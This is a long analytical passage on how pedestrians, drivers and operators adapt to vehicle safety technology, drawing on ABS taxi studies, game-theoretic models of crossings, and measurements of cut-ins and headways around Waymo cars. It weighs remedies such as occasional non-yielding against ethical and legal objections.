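The evidence on seat belts is less settled than the table suggests. Harvey and Durbin (1986) studied Britain's 1983 seat belt law and found 23 percent fewer deaths and serious injuries among car drivers, but 7.8 percent more deaths among pedestrians and 13.4 percent more among cyclists. They left open whether something other than the law caused the increases. Graham and a different Evans (1991) found a similar result in American data, but rejected risk homeostasis because people in cars had clearly benefited.

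The painted crosswalks are closer to the case of automated cars, because the people who adapted were pedestrians. Herms (1972) compared 400 marked crosswalks with 400 unmarked ones over five years. Cars hit 177 pedestrians in the marked crosswalks and 31 in the unmarked ones. More people used the marked crosswalks, but the rate of collisions per pedestrian was still about twice as high there. Evans thinks the paint made pedestrians feel safer without making drivers more careful. The comparison does not rule out that cities painted the crosswalks where crossing was already more dangerous.

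### The taxi studies of anti-lock brakes

In *Notes on the Interpretation of Traffic Accident Data and of Risk Homeostasis* (1986), Wilde replied to Evans and asked for controlled field experiments, because people can argue about old accident records indefinitely. Aschenbrenner and Biehl report such an experiment in *Improved safety through improved technical measures* (1994). They randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to otherwise identical taxis with or without ABS, collected accident data from 1981 to 1983, and studied driving behavior and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

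Random assignment is important here because people who buy ABS may differ from other drivers. Winston et al. (2006) found that safety-conscious drivers were more likely to acquire it, whereas Evans cites German insurance data that may reflect riskier drivers choosing it.

The taxis with ABS had slightly more accidents than the others, though the difference could be due to chance. Their drivers drove faster, took curves more sharply, kept to their lane less accurately and more often forced somebody to act quickly to avoid a collision. In a further year of records from the same company, the taxis with ABS had more accidents on slippery roads, where the system should help most. Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways drivers had compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating their safety in certain conditions.

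Risk homeostasis predicts this result for ABS. Evans, however, notes that the crashes ABS seemed to cause were less severe than those it prevented, so he counts the Munich result as a benefit, though a smaller one than expected. The expected benefit, from an engineering estimate, was 10 to 15 percent fewer severe crashes if every German car had ABS.

In Oslo, Sagberg and colleagues (1997) filmed 213 taxis on their way to the airport and questioned the drivers when they arrived. Taxis with ABS followed the vehicle ahead at 2.2 seconds and those without it at 2.8 seconds, a difference of almost 9 meters at 52 km/h. Sagberg and colleagues found no difference in speed, possibly because traffic was too dense for drivers to choose their own. They concluded that drivers compensate more for ABS than for airbags. Unlike the Munich team, they did not decide who drove which taxi, so drivers who already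 followed closely may have been more likely to have ABS.

Mazzae and colleagues looked for adaptation to ABS among ordinary drivers. They measured the speed of passing cars and filmed their license plates from bridges over four Ohio highways, then used vehicle records to find out which cars had ABS. Cars with ABS were slightly faster at every site, but the differences were not statistically significant. Mazzae and colleagues concluded that drivers do not adapt to ABS in everyday driving.

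The Ohio study's data do not support so broad a conclusion, because the study did not measure following distance. The Oslo taxis with ABS were not faster either, but they followed more closely. A developer who checks only one behavior can miss a change in another. For example, if drivers learn that an automated car will make room for them, they may leave the same gap when they cut in but brake harder afterwards.

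Ordinary drivers may also have had less opportunity to learn than taxi drivers, who spend all day on the road. When researchers in the same American program pushed a Styrofoam car into the path of unsuspecting drivers, 69 percent of those on dry pavement did not brake hard enough to trigger ABS or lock the wheels.

### How much of the benefit people use up

The crash statistics that Vrolix collected also suggest that ABS changed the types of accidents more than their number. Evans and Gerrish (1996) estimated that on wet roads ABS reduced the risk of running into the car ahead by 32 percent but increased the risk of being hit from behind by 30 percent, probably because a following car without ABS could not stop as quickly. An Australian study found 36 percent more crashes in which a car left the road, but no net change in crashes overall. The insurers' claims data in *Auto Safety and Human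 Adaptation* show about 8 claims per 100 vehicles for both 1991 models without ABS and 1992 models with it. Winston et al., who used data on individual drivers, found no significant effect of ABS or airbags.

Adaptation may not be the only reason some drivers don't benefit from ABS. TRL, a British transport research organization, reports that accidents increased among older men and women who drove cars with ABS. It concludes that something in the design of these systems keeps many drivers from benefiting, even when they know about ABS. One explanation it considers is that younger men tend to have a physical advantage in using the system.

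Other equipment has done better. Vaa et al. (2013) report that electronic stability control, which helps a driver whose car is starting to skid, seems to reduce every type of accident except those with pedestrians, cyclists and animals. This may be because drivers rarely feel it working, so they have little to learn from. Schleinitz et al. (2018) recorded the trips of 76 cyclists, 56 percent of them made with a helmet, and found that wearing one made no significant difference to the cyclists' speed.

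Neither f = 0 nor f = −1 is a safe default for an analyst, because the response depends on whether people can feel the change and have something to gain from it. Both conditions hold for a car that visibly brakes for others. But most of these studies are of people adapting to equipment in their own vehicle, and only the crosswalk study provides much evidence about bystanders, so the effect sizes may not carry over.

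### Drift in organizations

People inside the organization that runs the machine can adapt as well. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, described this process in 1997. Managers press for lower costs, and workers look for easier ways to work. Both pressures move everyday practice closer to the limit of safe operation. Because the system usually has several layers of protection, weakening one has no visible effect. One of his examples was the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after leaving harbor with its bow doors open. The people who designed the ship, planned its timetable and loaded it had each made decisions that seemed reasonable from their own position.

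Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, regards safety as a property of the whole system, which can fail even when every part does what its designers specified. The Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because its software mistook a signal from the unfolding legs for a touchdown and shut off the engines, although neither the legs nor the software had broken. Leveson also warns that systems tend to move toward higher risk over time, and that one part can change while the others stay the same.

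The evidence on ABS supports part of this argument. The American program found no systematic hardware faults, and ABS shortened stops on almost every surface except loose gravel, but the expected fall in crashes did not appear. A company that runs automated taxis could drift in a similar way if it asked one remote supervisor to watch first five cars instead of three, and then eight, because nothing had gone wrong so far.

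Drift threatens assumptions that rest on habits, rules or staffing, but not those that rest on a physical limit such as tire grip.

The evidence from roads also does not show that people always use up the whole margin. The idea of drift is hard to refute. After an accident, investigators can nearly always find practices that had become more relaxed, but nobody investigates the organizations where practices relaxed and no accident followed. Rasmussen and Leveson give good reasons to keep checking an assumption about an organization, but they do not estimate how soon the assumption will fail.

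### Changes that improve safety

Some adaptation makes traffic safer. When the United States imposed a national speed limit of 55 mph in 1974, accident rates also fell on roads that the change did not affect. Evans mentions that drivers may have carried the habit of driving more slowly over to other roads, but so much else changed that year that he does not confidently attribute the decline to the limit. He also found that, relative to the number of cars registered, collisions between two small cars caused 30 percent fewer injuries and deaths than collisions between two large ones. A driver in a collision between small cars was more than twice as likely to be badly hurt, so drivers of small cars apparently took enough extra care to more than offset the added danger.

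Something similar could happen around automated cars that keep to the speed limit. A driver stuck behind one has to slow down, which is only a reaction. If she also drives more slowly when the road ahead is empty, she has adapted. Drivers who learn that the car brakes early might also leave more room behind it.

### A table for the analyst

To fill in the table for a particular machine, the analyst asks what the members of each group can notice, what they could gain and what would stop them. The directions below are predictions that the developer still has to test by measurement.

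| Group | What it can learn | Likely direction | Assumption at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians who live or work on the route | The car stops for anyone who steps out | They accept shorter gaps and cross on red more often | Pedestrians wait at a red light and keep a minimum distance |
| Visitors on foot | How other companies' cars behave, or what people say about them | Uncertain, and some may expect a stop that the car cannot make | Pedestrians look before they cross |
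| Cyclists | The car waits behind them and keeps its distance | They move in ahead of it more readily | Limits on how quickly a cyclist changes direction |
| Drivers who cut in | The car brakes to restore the gap | They leave shorter gaps and may brake harder afterwards | No more than 10 percent of cut-ins leave less than 5 meters |
| Drivers behind the car | When it brakes, and that it keeps to the speed limit | They leave more room and slow down, or they overtake more often | The following driver's response time and least braking |
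| Supervisors | The car rarely needs help | Complacency | The driver takes over within four seconds |
| The company that runs the cars | The service works with fewer staff or in worse weather | It assigns more cars to each supervisor and widens the service | The staffing and road conditions for which the proof holds |

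## Predicting how others will treat a vehicle that always gives way

A car that stops for anyone who steps out gives pedestrians a reason to step out. Developers can use game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to turn this worry into a testable prediction.

### Chicken at a crosswalk

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. If neither swerves, they crash, which is worse for both than losing. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) applies the game to a pedestrian and a car at a crosswalk without a traffic light.

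Each side can go first or give way, which produces four outcomes. The seconds below are illustrative.

| | The car gives way | The car drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **The pedestrian crosses** | She loses nothing, and the car loses 5 seconds | They collide |
| **The pedestrian waits** | Both lose time | She loses 10 seconds, and the car loses nothing |

In a Nash equilibrium, neither side gains by changing its choice alone. This game has two in which both sides make a definite choice. Either the pedestrian crosses and the car gives way, or she waits and the car drives on. The payoffs do not determine which one people settle on, so local custom matters. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* explains that where pedestrians normally wait, crossing is riskier, which gives them more reason to wait.

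According to Millard-Ball, pedestrians on most streets today wait even when they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose in a collision than the driver and can't rule out that the driver is drunk or distracted.

If everyone knows that a car always gives way, the right-hand column of the table no longer applies. The pedestrian loses nothing by crossing and 10 seconds by waiting, so she crosses. In Millard-Ball's model, the pedestrian gave way to a human driver but crossed first when the car was self-driving.

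### The pedestrian's calculation

No car stops every time, so the pedestrian still has to weigh a small risk. Crossing is the better choice if

T > p · C

where T is the time she saves, p is the probability that the car fails to stop, and C is the cost of being hit, also measured in seconds. Camara, Romano and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles*, remark that a crash usually costs millions of times more than a second of commuting time. Suppose, then, that C is 10 million seconds and that waiting takes 10 seconds. The failure rates in the table are also illustrative.

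| Approaching car | Probability that it fails to stop | Expected loss from crossing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 seconds | Wait |
| Break-even point | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 seconds | Either |
| Automated car | 1 in 10,000,000 | 1 second | Cross |

The pedestrian decides whether to cross based on what she thinks the failure rate is. If she thinks it is 1 in 10 million but it is actually 1 in 100,000, she will cross even though she loses 100 seconds on average by crossing. People can therefore put themselves in danger when a safety record is good but not as good as they think.

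She also has to know which cars are automated. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* reports that this is one of the assumptions behind Millard-Ball's prediction. If she cannot tell the cars apart, her risk is the average across all cars. At the rates above, more than 99 percent of cars would have to be automated before crossing was the better choice for her. If she can recognize automated cars by their roof sensors, the prediction applies to the first one she meets.

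Millard-Ball adds the condition that the car must have enough distance to brake. At 52 km/h, a car that responds in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s² stops in about 20 meters. On a wet road where it can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 33 meters. A pedestrian who has learned on dry days that 25 meters is enough and steps out at that distance in the rain would be hit at about 29 km/h. The assumption to monitor is therefore that pedestrians keep a minimum distance, and the distance needed depends on conditions they may not consider.

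The same calculation applies to drivers who cut in, but a driver's car protects her, so she loses less in a collision. If a collision were as bad for her as losing 100,000 seconds, cutting in to save 10 seconds would be worth it at any failure rate below 1 in 10,000. She needs much less confidence in the machine than the pedestrian does. Millard-Ball expects that automated cars might also cut in on each other for this reason.

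He told The Register (*Self-driving cars doomed to be bullied by pedestrians*, 2016) that some people would let the cars through while others would assert their legal rights, and that asserting those rights becomes worthwhile once there are enough self-driving cars on the street.

### Sequential chicken

In Millard-Ball's game each side decides once, but people approaching a crossing watch each other and adjust. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and Markkula, 2018) models this as a game called sequential chicken. Two sides approach the same point along a grid of squares, and on each turn both choose at the same time whether to move one square or two. Neither can steer aside, and their positions are the only signals they give each other. Both want to get through quickly, but they crash if they arrive together.

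The model works backwards from the end. Suppose the two are level on the last turn at which either can still avoid the crash. In a simplified version of that turn, slowing down costs one turn of time and a crash costs as much as 100 turns. If X knew that Y would slow down, X would go fast, and Y would reason the same way about X. When neither has any advantage over the other, the stable solution is for each to go fast with a probability q that makes both options equally costly:

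100 · q = 1

Each therefore goes fast 1 percent of the time, and in one encounter out of 10,000 both do so and crash.

The expected losses on that turn then become the payoffs for the turn before. If v(y, x) is the expected result when the two are y and x squares from the crossing point, finding it means solving a small game with four possible outcomes:

v(y−1, x−1), v(y−1, x−2), v(y−2, x−1), v(y−2, x−2)

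Repeating this for every pair of positions gives a complete plan for both sides. Some of these small games have several equilibria, so Fox and colleagues also proposed a way for two strangers to choose the same one without communicating.

Camara, Fox and their colleagues conclude that when position is the only signal, the best behavior for both sides must include some chance of a collision. If one side always gave way, the other would always take advantage of it. A vehicle that always gave way in a busy street would then make no progress, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. The researchers worked on the model after trials of automated minibuses in Europe in which some pedestrians learned to step out in front of the vehicles deliberately.

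In the basic model, a crash is equally bad for both sides. *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (2022), a review of this research, explains that when one side has more to lose, as a pedestrian does, that side gives way more often.

### What the laboratory versions measured

The model's predictions depend on how people weigh a crash against lost time, so the researchers tried to measure this. In the board-game version, 16 people played in pairs, starting 10 squares from the crossing point and choosing their moves with hidden cards. Each pair played three games as if commuting to the office, then three in which the first to cross won two chocolates, the second won one, and neither won any if they crashed. The players valued saving time above avoiding a crash, and they crashed more often when chocolate was at stake.

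In *Towards pedestrian-AV interaction*, Camara, Cosar and colleagues had 18 university staff and students play a game on 40-centimeter squares marked on the floor, taking a turn about every two seconds. In the best-fitting model, a crash was worth −30 and a turn of time was worth 45, so a crash was only as bad as losing two thirds of a turn. About 11 percent of the players' moves departed from the model's best strategy.

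Camara and colleagues regard this valuation as unrealistic. The players knew the laboratory was safe and may have treated the game as a race, and the worst they risked was bumping into a colleague. The low rate of departures is therefore weak evidence about how people would behave in front of a car.

Virtual reality made people more careful. Camara, Dickinson and Fox (2021), in *Evaluating Pedestrian Interaction Preferences with a Game Theoretic Autonomous Vehicle*, asked 11 people wearing headsets to cross a road as a virtual car approached from the right. The sequential chicken model controlled the car, which drove at 30 km/h and could slow to 15 km/h but never stopped. The participants crossed ahead of it in only 6 of 55 encounters. They usually did so after the first few trials, once they were more confident about how the car drove, which is a small sign of learning within one session.

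This experiment's estimate puts the value of a crash at −330 and the value of time at zero. Camara and colleagues describe this as valuing a crash 330 times as much as a saving of 0.02 seconds, the length of one turn. Taken literally, this makes a crash as bad as a delay of 6.6 seconds. Camara, Dickinson and colleagues gave an earlier estimate from virtual reality of about 8 times in *Towards game theoretic AV controllers*, which would make a crash as bad as a delay of 0.16 seconds. People do not see being run over as equivalent to such short delays. Camara and colleagues also concede in the 2021 paper that their data may not be able to distinguish −330 from a far more negative value. The experiments show that people in a realistic scene put safety first, but the estimates are not fit for a safety argument.

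In another of the 2021 experiments, six people met a small vehicle on a path in a virtual park. It could slow to 4 km/h, and they crossed ahead of it in 30 of 88 encounters (34 percent). Camara and colleagues attribute the difference to the lower speed. People do seem more willing to cross ahead of a vehicle that slows to walking pace, although the group was small and the setting also differed. Nobody had told the participants that the vehicles were automated, so the experiments do not test what people do when they know a machine will give way.

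### Do people play the equilibrium?

Sequential chicken assumes that each side works out its best strategy and expects the other to do the same. Kalantari, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Driver-Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings*, tested whether a Nash equilibrium describes real behavior at crossings without traffic lights. They linked a driving simulator to a room with a street projected on its walls and floor, so a driver and a pedestrian could meet safely in the same virtual scene.

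Thirty-two pairs each took part in 40 trials. Half of the trials were at zebra crossings, where drivers should give way under British rules, and half were at an unmarked place on the road. The car was between 3 and 7 seconds away when the pedestrian stepped up to the curb, although gaps of 2 seconds also appear in the paper's results. Kalantari and colleagues told both people in each pair to imagine they were late for an important meeting but wanted to stay safe.

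The pedestrians differed widely in how readily they went first. At the zebra crossing, 9 of the 32 went first in every trial, however close the car was, and all 32 went first at gaps longer than 3 seconds. At the unmarked crossing, three never went first.

Kalantari and colleagues then compared five models that predict how likely the pedestrian is to go first. Two calculated a Nash equilibrium, each from a different set of payoffs. Two others applied a method from behavioral game theory to the same two sets of payoffs. In this method, each side builds up a preference step by step while guessing what the other will do, and sometimes chooses the worse option. The fifth was a simple statistical model based on the gap and the pedestrian's waiting time.

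The best behavioral model reduced the typical prediction error by 70 percent at zebra crossings and 67 percent at unmarked ones, compared with a Nash model from earlier research. Part of the improvement comes from better payoffs. But at the unmarked crossing, the same payoffs produced the worst of the five models when combined with a Nash equilibrium and the best when combined with the behavioral method. The simple statistical model came second, ahead of both Nash models, even though it does not represent the driver's reasoning.

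All the drivers in this experiment were human, and the study did not follow pedestrians as they gained experience with one type of car. The experiment is evidence against any model that assumes people find the equilibrium, including sequential chicken with its finely balanced probabilities of going fast. Millard-Ball's prediction assumes less, because when a car gives way every time, the pedestrian does not have to guess how the car predicts she will act. She only has to believe that it will stop and to prefer crossing to waiting.

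The direction of his prediction therefore still holds, but people will not all respond alike, and the model can't predict how many will change their behavior or how fast. Pedestrians went first much more readily at the kind of crossing where the rules required drivers to give way, so a car that gives way everywhere may lead people to treat any stretch of road like a zebra crossing. This is an inference from behavior around human drivers, and a developer would have to measure whether it holds for autonomous cars.

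Even a minority of pedestrians can make an assumption false. For example, a safety argument that assumes at most 1 percent of pedestrians step out within 30 meters fails once 2 percent do, whatever the other 98 percent have learned.

### Making it costly to step out

Most proposed remedies raise p · C above the time the pedestrian saves. A penalty can be severe and rare or mild and frequent. The table uses illustrative costs to show how often each penalty would have to occur to cancel out a saving of 10 seconds. It assumes a $50 fine and a pedestrian who values her time at $20 an hour.

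| Penalty | Cost to the pedestrian | How often it must occur |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 10,000,000 seconds | Once in 1,000,000 crossings |
| Fine | 9,000 seconds | Once in 900 crossings |
| The car comes uncomfortably close | 20 seconds | Once in 2 crossings |

### Occasionally refusing to yield

The 2022 review presents optimal play in sequential chicken as a solution to the freezing robot problem. The vehicle would sometimes not yield, and much less often this would end in a collision. The risk of a collision would persuade enough pedestrians to wait.

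The ethical objection is that the car would deliberately endanger people, including a child or someone who misjudged the distance as well as a person taking advantage. It would also hit people regularly. If people stepped out in front of a company's cars 10,000 times a day, and the cars drove on once in a million times, they would hit someone about every 100 days. At that rate, pedestrians would still be no worse off crossing than waiting.

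A car that sometimes refused to give way would also raise legal problems. According to the same review, most current automated vehicles always stop for pedestrians or steer around them "for legal and safety reasons". A car that could have stopped and did not would also break the RSS rule on evasive action. Its developer would protect an assumption about people but lose both RSS guarantees the proof was meant to provide, one about collisions and the other about responsibility.

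Supporters of having automated vehicles pose some threat can cite Camara and colleagues, who point out in the 2021 paper that human drivers would not let pedestrians push in front every time and would usually drive in a way that suggests some threat. The researchers argue that without any threat, automated vehicles risk making no progress. But Millard-Ball attributes much of pedestrians' caution to drunk and inattentive drivers, and keeping traffic moving does not justify that danger.

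The threat may also be impractical. People can't feel a one-in-a-million risk, so they would probably learn of the threat only from news of a death, and the public might then demand that the company withdraw the cars.

A developer could instead bluff by having the car slow down but not stop unless it has to. In the first virtual-reality experiment, a car that slowed only to 15 km/h kept most people on the curb. A real car at that speed can stop in about 4 meters if it responds in half a second and brakes at 4 m/s², so it could appear unlikely to stop and still be able to. The bluff works only until someone steps out, sees the car stop, and learns that it gives way.

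### Milder penalties

Camara and colleagues want to avoid deliberate collisions, so they propose replacing that rare, extreme penalty with a common, mild one, such as the discomfort people feel when something enters their personal space. An automated car could then make progress within existing rules. The board-game paper also mentions horns and water jets.

Driving close to people uses up some of the distance that the safety proof relies on, so the developer would have to prove that the car can still stop in the distance left. The discomfort may also be worst for people who move slowly or are easily frightened, including those crossing where they have a right to. A horn disturbs the whole street, and spraying a stranger with water could well count as assault. The reply is that all of these are far less serious than a collision, and that drivers already use horns.

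It is less clear whether mild penalties would keep deterring people. If a car regularly comes close to people but never touches them, they may get used to it. Their discomfort would then matter less to them than the time saved, and the developer would have to bring the car closer to get the same effect.

### Signals

In sequential chicken, the chance of a collision arises when position is the only signal, so Fox and colleagues suggest that other signals could reduce it. A car might use lights or its position within the lane to show whether it intends to stop. This would help when two road users keep trying to yield to each other, which Camara and colleagues note can be almost as dangerous as both insisting on going first.

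Signals are less useful with people who take advantage of a car that always yields. A light that means "I am going first" has no effect if the car always stops anyway. For the signal to work, the car would have to actually go first, which again means refusing to yield. The car's movement may also matter more than any added signal. The 2021 paper cites studies in which eye contact with a driver played no major role and the vehicle's motion was enough to show its intention, though another study found that external displays changed how people crossed.

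A developer could also make automated cars look like any others, so that pedestrians can't identify them. By the earlier calculation, this would deter people until nearly every car was automated. It would also hide information that might help pedestrians, such as that a particular company's cars respond late.

### Enforcement and street design

Millard-Ball writes that planners could protect traffic speeds by removing crosswalks, putting up fences along the sidewalk and enforcing jaywalking rules more strictly. Scientific American adds that the law could place most of the liability for a collision on pedestrians who break the rules. Fines don't injure anyone, and in the table they work if police fine one crossing in 900, which they could do on a busy street.

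But much of the behavior Millard-Ball predicts is legal. Pedestrians who now wait at a crosswalk even though they have priority would stop waiting. Fining them would require changing the law, and removing the crosswalks would take away a legal right because drivers had begun to respect it. Fences also lengthen the walk for everyone, including people who never cross in front of a car. Supporters of enforcement can reply that buses and ambulances also get stuck when people cross wherever they like.

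A city could instead accept slower cars. Millard-Ball suggests streets designed for pedestrians, with passengers dropped off at the edge of busy commercial districts. The safety argument could then assume much less about pedestrians, because the car would drive slowly enough to stop for nearly anyone who steps out. Trips would take longer, however, and in one of his scenarios passengers go back to driving themselves for that reason, so pedestrians face human drivers again.

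## Measuring change among pedestrians and other drivers

Millard-Ball predicts that people will take advantage of a car that always gives way, but not how many will or how soon. Researchers have tried to measure this on roads, in simulators and in crash records. Most studies compare behavior around automated and ordinary cars at a single point in time, which is a weak test of whether anyone has learned to take advantage of the automated ones.

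### How the study of cut-ins worked

Alhuraish and colleagues used recordings from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which Waymo's researchers published in 2021. A Waymo car's sensors log its position and those of nearby vehicles ten times a second. The team kept 25,906 recordings, about 65 hours in total, in which the car drove at 18 km/h or more for at least five seconds.

A program then searched for cut-ins. Among other conditions, a vehicle had to enter the target's lane no more than 25 meters ahead of it and take between 0.5 and 6 seconds to change lanes. The target was either the Waymo car or any other vehicle within 75 meters of it, so the cut-ins on Waymo cars and those on other vehicles come from the same streets at the same times.

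| Gap as the other car enters the lane | 706 cut-ins ahead of the Waymo car | 3,172 cut-ins ahead of human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 meters | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| 5 to 10 meters | 58.9% | 37.4% |
| 10 meters or more | 32.0% | 48.2% |
| Median | 7.58 meters | 9.57 meters |

Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 6 times in 100 million. The effect is still modest. In a random pair of cut-ins, one from each group, the gap ahead of the Waymo car would be shorter about 57 percent of the time.

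Drivers also cut in ahead of the Waymo car at higher speeds, with a median of 51.7 km/h compared with 37.7 km/h. To check whether speed explained the shorter gaps, Alhuraish and colleagues repeated the comparison for target cars traveling at 40 to 65 km/h. The median gaps were then 7.51 and 9.25 meters, so most of the difference remained.

### Problems with the cut-in figures

The paper contradicts itself about which car is faster in a cut-in. It defines the speed difference as the speed of the car cutting in minus the speed of the car it cuts in front of, and gives a median of 6.9 km/h when the second car is a Waymo. By that definition, the car cutting in is usually faster. But the paper also states that the Waymo car was at least as fast in 91.4 percent of cut-ins.

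The first reading is more likely, because a time to collision can be calculated only when the car behind is closing in, and the researchers could calculate one for only 61 of the 706 cut-ins. If that reading is right, most drivers were pulling away as they entered. A car that enters 7.6 meters ahead and is moving 6.9 km/h faster than the car behind is 9.5 meters ahead one second later. The replayed cut-in, in which the Waymo car was closing at 3 meters per second, would be in a small minority. The argument for exploitation would also be weaker, since Alhuraish and colleagues take the speed difference as a sign that drivers expect the automated car to make room.

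Two other figures look wrong. The paper defines the minimum distance as the smallest gap during the lane change, so it cannot be larger than the gap at entry. Yet the median minimum distance ahead of the Waymo car is 12.10 meters, about a car's length more than the entry gap. The researchers may have measured the two distances from different points on the cars. The median lane change also lasts only 0.6 seconds, close to the 0.5 seconds the program required, so the program may have timed only part of many lane changes.

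A more serious problem is that the Waymo car's long following distance could explain the result, as Alhuraish and colleagues concede. Some human drivers leave so little room to the car ahead that nobody can cut in, and others leave a great deal. A machine that keeps a long, regular distance nearly always leaves enough room to cut in. Cut-ins ahead of it would then cluster at medium gaps, with fewer very short or very long ones, as they do in the table. The paper doesn't report the space ahead of the target car, so nobody can test this explanation with its figures.

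The recordings may also be too old to show much learning. Waymo opened its service to the public in San Francisco in 2022, a year after it published the dataset. Test cars had been on the streets for years by then, but most drivers in the recordings probably had little experience with automated cars.

Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that automated cars keep at least two more meters of distance when a vehicle in the next lane might cut in. This would help with the gaps they measured, but the larger space ahead of the car might invite more cut-ins. A developer who follows the advice should measure the gaps again afterwards.

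### Following and gap acceptance in other studies

Several teams have studied how closely people follow an automated car. They usually measure headway, the time between the two cars passing the same point. At 52 km/h, a headway of 1.5 seconds is about 22 meters.

Rahmati and colleagues (2019) asked people to drive behind an automated Chevrolet Bolt at Texas A&M University. They felt more comfortable and kept shorter headways behind the automated car than behind a human driver, according to a review in *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues, 2024). In the Netherlands, Soni and colleagues (2022) used a car that appeared automated but had a hidden human driver. Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025) report in *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* that the 18 participants accepted smaller gaps and kept shorter headways around this car,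 although their car-following did not differ significantly overall.

Wen and colleagues (2022) found that drivers kept shorter headways behind Waymo's cars in the company's public recordings. Later papers disagree on whether drivers also became less steady. Alhuraish and colleagues write that those in Wen's study did, whereas Rahmani and colleagues, reviewing studies of such recordings, describe steadier driving.

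Other results are weaker or point the other way. Mahdinia and colleagues tested nine drivers and found that following an automated car made traffic more stable and lowered crash risk. In field experiments by Zhao and colleagues, drivers responded differently only when they could see that the car ahead was automated. In another field study, reviewed by Rahmani and colleagues, people who believed in the technology followed more closely, but skeptics did not. Beliefs seem to matter in the last two studies, so news reports could change behavior even where nobody has encountered an automated car.

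Drivers who follow a smoother car more closely may only be reacting to how it drives. A driver whose rule is "keep enough distance for the braking I expect" will keep less distance from any car that brakes gently, whether a person or a computer is driving it.

### A change in traffic that looked like adaptation

*Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a change in traffic can be mistaken for a change in drivers. Sixty-three people each drove on a simulated motorway four times, with automated trucks making up 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent of the generated traffic, in random order. They spent 28.5 percent of their following time at gaps under 1.5 seconds when the trucks made up 20 percent of traffic, and 18.1 percent when the trucks made up 80 percent.

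This could suggest that people become more careful as automated trucks become common. But drivers kept longer gaps behind trucks than behind cars at every level, and their gaps behind each type of vehicle did not change. They simply spent more time behind trucks, 48 percent of their following time instead of 8 percent. Suppose that people spend 30.6 percent of their time behind cars at short gaps, and 4.6 percent of their time behind trucks, whatever the traffic:

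0.92 × 30.6 + 0.08 × 4.6 = 28.5

0.52 × 30.6 + 0.48 × 4.6 = 18.1

In an illustrative calculation, these two fixed rates reproduce both results with no adaptation. The participants were 18 to 45 years old and were recruited through emails to university students. Each drive lasted about eight minutes, so the experiment doesn't rule out adaptation over months. It does show that an average over all vehicles can change a lot while every driver's rule stays the same.

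### Who goes first at an intersection

*Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an experiment in which 50 New Yorkers drove through a virtual four-way intersection with yield signs. The automated car matched their speed so that both arrived at about the same time. One version always yielded, one never did, and one imitated human drivers. In some scenarios, the automated car had the right of way.

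| Automated car | Person went first, all scenarios | Person went first when the car had the right of way |
|---|---|---|
| Always yields | 151 of 199 (76%) | 54 of 75 (72%) |
| Imitates human drivers | 116 of 200 (58%) | 34 of 75 (45%) |
| Never yields | 10 of 195 (5%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |

People took the right of way from the car that always yielded much more often than from the one that imitated human drivers. A safety argument that assumes others respect the car's right of way would therefore depend heavily on the car's policy. The experiment does not show learning, because participants could see the car slow down and respond on their first encounter. Even with the yielding car, about a quarter of encounters ended with the person waiting.

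One limit of the design is that two of the three cars followed a fixed rule about yielding. Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, note that most simulator studies of drivers use automated cars with simple, pre-programmed behavior. People might learn something different from a real car that adjusts to the other driver.

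### What the driver studies add up to

Two analyses of Waymo's recordings are harder to explain as simple exploitation. Chung and colleagues sorted 7,636 lane changes by how cooperative each driver was and estimated what each side gained. Few of the lane changes were games of chicken. When they simulated repeated lane changes with these gains, cooperation increased over time regardless of how many cars were automated, the opposite of what Millard-Ball's reasoning suggests. But the gains were estimated from a single snapshot, and they caution that their paper is mainly about method because the dataset contains inaccuracies.

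Rahmani and colleagues studied intersections where every approach has a stop sign, using recordings from Waymo and from Lyft, which also ran automated test cars. Human drivers behaved more consistently toward automated cars than toward each other, but the automated cars' caution could also surprise human drivers and create danger. The results differed between the two companies, so a developer should not base its assumptions on a competitor's data.

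| Study | Design and sample | Difference around automated vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Rahmati and colleagues (2019) | Field test behind an automated car | Shorter headways |
| Soni and colleagues (2022) | Field test with a hidden driver, 18 people | Smaller gaps and shorter headways, but no significant difference in car-following |
| Wen and colleagues (2022) | Waymo recordings | Shorter headways |
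| Mahdinia and colleagues | Field test, nine people | More stable traffic, lower crash risk |
| Zhao and colleagues | Field test with and without visible signs of automation | A difference only when drivers could identify the car |
| Rahmani and colleagues | Waymo and Lyft recordings at stop signs | More consistent driving by people, with some surprises |
| Chung and colleagues | 7,636 lane changes in Waymo recordings | More cooperation over time, in simulation only |
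| Alhuraish and colleagues | 706 and 3,172 cut-ins in Waymo recordings | Median gap 2 meters shorter |
| Chen and colleagues | Simulator, 63 people | Fewer short gaps overall, no change behind either type of vehicle |
| Broaddus and colleagues | Simulator, 50 people | More people going first when the car always yields |

Shorter distances appear in most of the road studies, so a developer should expect them. We don't know how much of the difference comes from experience, because none of these comparisons followed the same drivers over months. Rahmani and colleagues also mention researchers who question the recordings, partly because an automated car's sensors may give a biased picture of the traffic around it.

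### Pedestrians around driverless vehicles

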